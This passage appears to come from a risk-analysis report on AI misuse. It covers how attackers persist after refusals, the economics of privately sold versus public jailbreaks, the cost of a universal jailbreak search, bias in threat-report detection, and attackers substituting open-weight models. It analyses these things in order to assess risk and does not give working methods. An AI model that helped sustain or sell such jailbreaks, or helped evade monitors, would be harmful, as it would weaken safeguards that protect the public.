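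The RAND study also gives some evidence of how persistent people are after a refusal. The model refused at least one query from half of the participants with AI access, and 40% of those, or about a fifth of everyone with AI access, needed three or more follow-ups. A few follow-ups aren't much of an obstacle, but the participants had been asked to complete the tasks and didn't risk losing an account or going to prison. A criminal might give up sooner for fear of being caught, or much later because the reward is greater.

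### Shared and sold jailbreaks

The number of people who can find a jailbreak may be much smaller than the number who use one. The ransomware trade already works this way. According to the sources Murray and colleagues collected, suppliers take about 20% of each ransom and leave the break-in to affiliates. Criminals could also rent attack tools that few of them could have built. Blackhole, a kit for attacking web browsers, once cost $1,500 a year, while more exclusive kits cost up to $10,000 a month.

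If somebody sold a jailbreak on similar terms, 14 subscribers paying $1,500 each would cover the hypothetical $20,000 it cost to find. The seller would want to keep it from the developer, because a fix would end the business. A public jailbreak reaches more people but probably doesn't last as long. Fourteen customers using a private one for 180 days would have 2,520 days of access between them, while a thousand people using a public one for two days would have 2,000. The totals are similar, but the private jailbreak is far more dangerous in the hands of someone whose project needs months of help. A developer that fixes every public jailbreak within a day may hardly affect attackers who buy theirs privately.

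### What threat reports can show

Developers catch some real attackers, such as the scientists in Anthropic's 2026 threat report. A single confirmed case can show that a kind of attacker exists, and a safety case about novices leaves out people with scientific training. But a company can report only the people it detects, and it probably detects some kinds of attackers more easily than others.

Suppose 900 unskilled and 100 skilled people misuse a model in a year, and the developer catches half of the unskilled but only 5% of the skilled. The developer's report would cover 450 unskilled attackers and five skilled ones. A reader would conclude that about 1% of attackers are skilled, but the true share is 10% overall and 17% among those the developer missed.

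A developer that knew its detection rates could correct for this by dividing each count by the matching rate. The estimate depends heavily on the detection rate for skilled attackers. If the developer knows only that it catches between 1% and 10% of them, five detected cases are consistent with anywhere from 50 to 500 people. Even if the developer caught no skilled attackers, there could be dozens. At a detection rate of 5%, it would have a 5% chance of catching none out of 58.

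Threat reports also tend to understate persistence. When a developer bans someone after three days, nobody learns how much longer that person would have kept trying. Some will open a new account or switch to another company's model, where they may be counted as new attackers or missed entirely, so the number of banned accounts doesn't reliably show how many people were involved.

The reports would be more useful for estimating risk if they included what the attackers did after a refusal and which other models they used. Companies could publish this information as totals for each kind of attacker, without describing anyone's methods.

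### When another model gives the same help

An attacker who can't get past one model's safeguards can try a different model. FAR.AI's random search for a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and would have cost more than $14,200 on Fable 5. An attacker who would be satisfied with either model's help has no reason to pay the higher price.

Suppose there are 100 attackers a year. Each has a 1% chance of success without AI, 5% with the best unrestricted model available to anyone, and 6% with a stronger model whose safeguards have failed. If every attacker breaks the stronger model's safeguards, expected successes rise from five a year to six. If the unrestricted model did not exist, they would rise from one to six. The deployment failure probability is 100% in both cases, but breaking the safeguards adds five times as much harm in the second.

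The error can also go the other way. Even if the stronger model's safeguards never failed, attackers would still have five expected successes a year with the weaker model. A developer could truthfully report a perfect safeguard while the public remained almost as exposed as before. The developer therefore has to report the safeguard's reliability separately from the model's uplift, and say which alternatives it assumed when calculating the uplift.

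Open-weight models matter most here because nobody can fix or withdraw the copies once they are released. They also let attackers work without a company logging their requests, so an attacker who fears detection may prefer a weaker open model to a stronger one that requires an account. The security company F5 says open models are catching up with closed models in capability but not in security.

A closed model's safeguards matter until open models catch up. If that takes eight months, an attacker who finds a jailbreak one month after release gains seven months of extra access, while one who finds it after seven months gains only one. An attacker willing to wait doesn't need a jailbreak. The delay can still be valuable if defenders use it, for example to fix software flaws that the closed model has found.

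The same lag can mean a large difference in ability at one time and a small one at another. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve about 20% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. By October, according to Murray and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. An open model eight months behind would have solved fewer than half as many exercises as the leader. That difference would matter only to attackers who needed more than the weaker model could do. A lag measured on general benchmarks doesn't show whether the weaker model is good enough for a particular attack. To find out, testers would have to give both models the tasks that the safeguards are meant to block.

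### Which inputs are most uncertain

Murray and colleagues calculated how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in their nine cyber models, and found that no single input dominates. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they do, than about probabilities. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

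For ransomware with the AI of October 2025, the top of the simulated experts' 90% range for the chance of success is 34 times the bottom. The ratio is 16 for the number of gangs and 8 for attempts per gang. These ranges reflect only what the simulated experts were unsure of. If the starting figure of 700 affiliates is badly wrong, everyone who relied on it will share the error, but the ranges will be no wider.

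In biology, the number of serious attempts seems to be the weakest input. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and Clymer and colleagues give no value for it, and the expert survey combines it with everything else in a single forecast.

Trials can narrow the uncertainty about skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial that Active Site ran in mid-2025 to test how much language models help people with laboratory work. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the estimates moved much closer together. However, they had also seen one another's answers, so some of the agreement may have come from conformity instead of the data.

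The forecasters also said that if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful, they would expect an outbreak to be only twice as likely. That would make sense if, for example, a quarter of the risk came from people held back by the missing laboratory skill. Their share of the risk would rise fivefold and the rest would stay the same, doubling the total. So even with a very good trial, much of the estimate depends on who wants to attack and what else prevents them.

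Developers could learn more about the people who try to cause a disaster, although no trial can measure how many want to. They could agree on what counts as an attempt and pool their cases, so that one person using three companies' models isn't counted as three attackers. If they ran blind tests of their monitors with red-teamers of different skill levels, they could use the detection rates to correct their counts. To estimate how long people persist, they could record the hours each person spent before succeeding, quitting or being banned. They should treat a banned person's hours as a minimum, since that person might have kept trying.

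Developers are also the only ones who can measure how jailbreaks spread. After fixing a jailbreak, a developer can search its logs to see how many accounts used it, when each started, and whether that was before or after the jailbreak became public.
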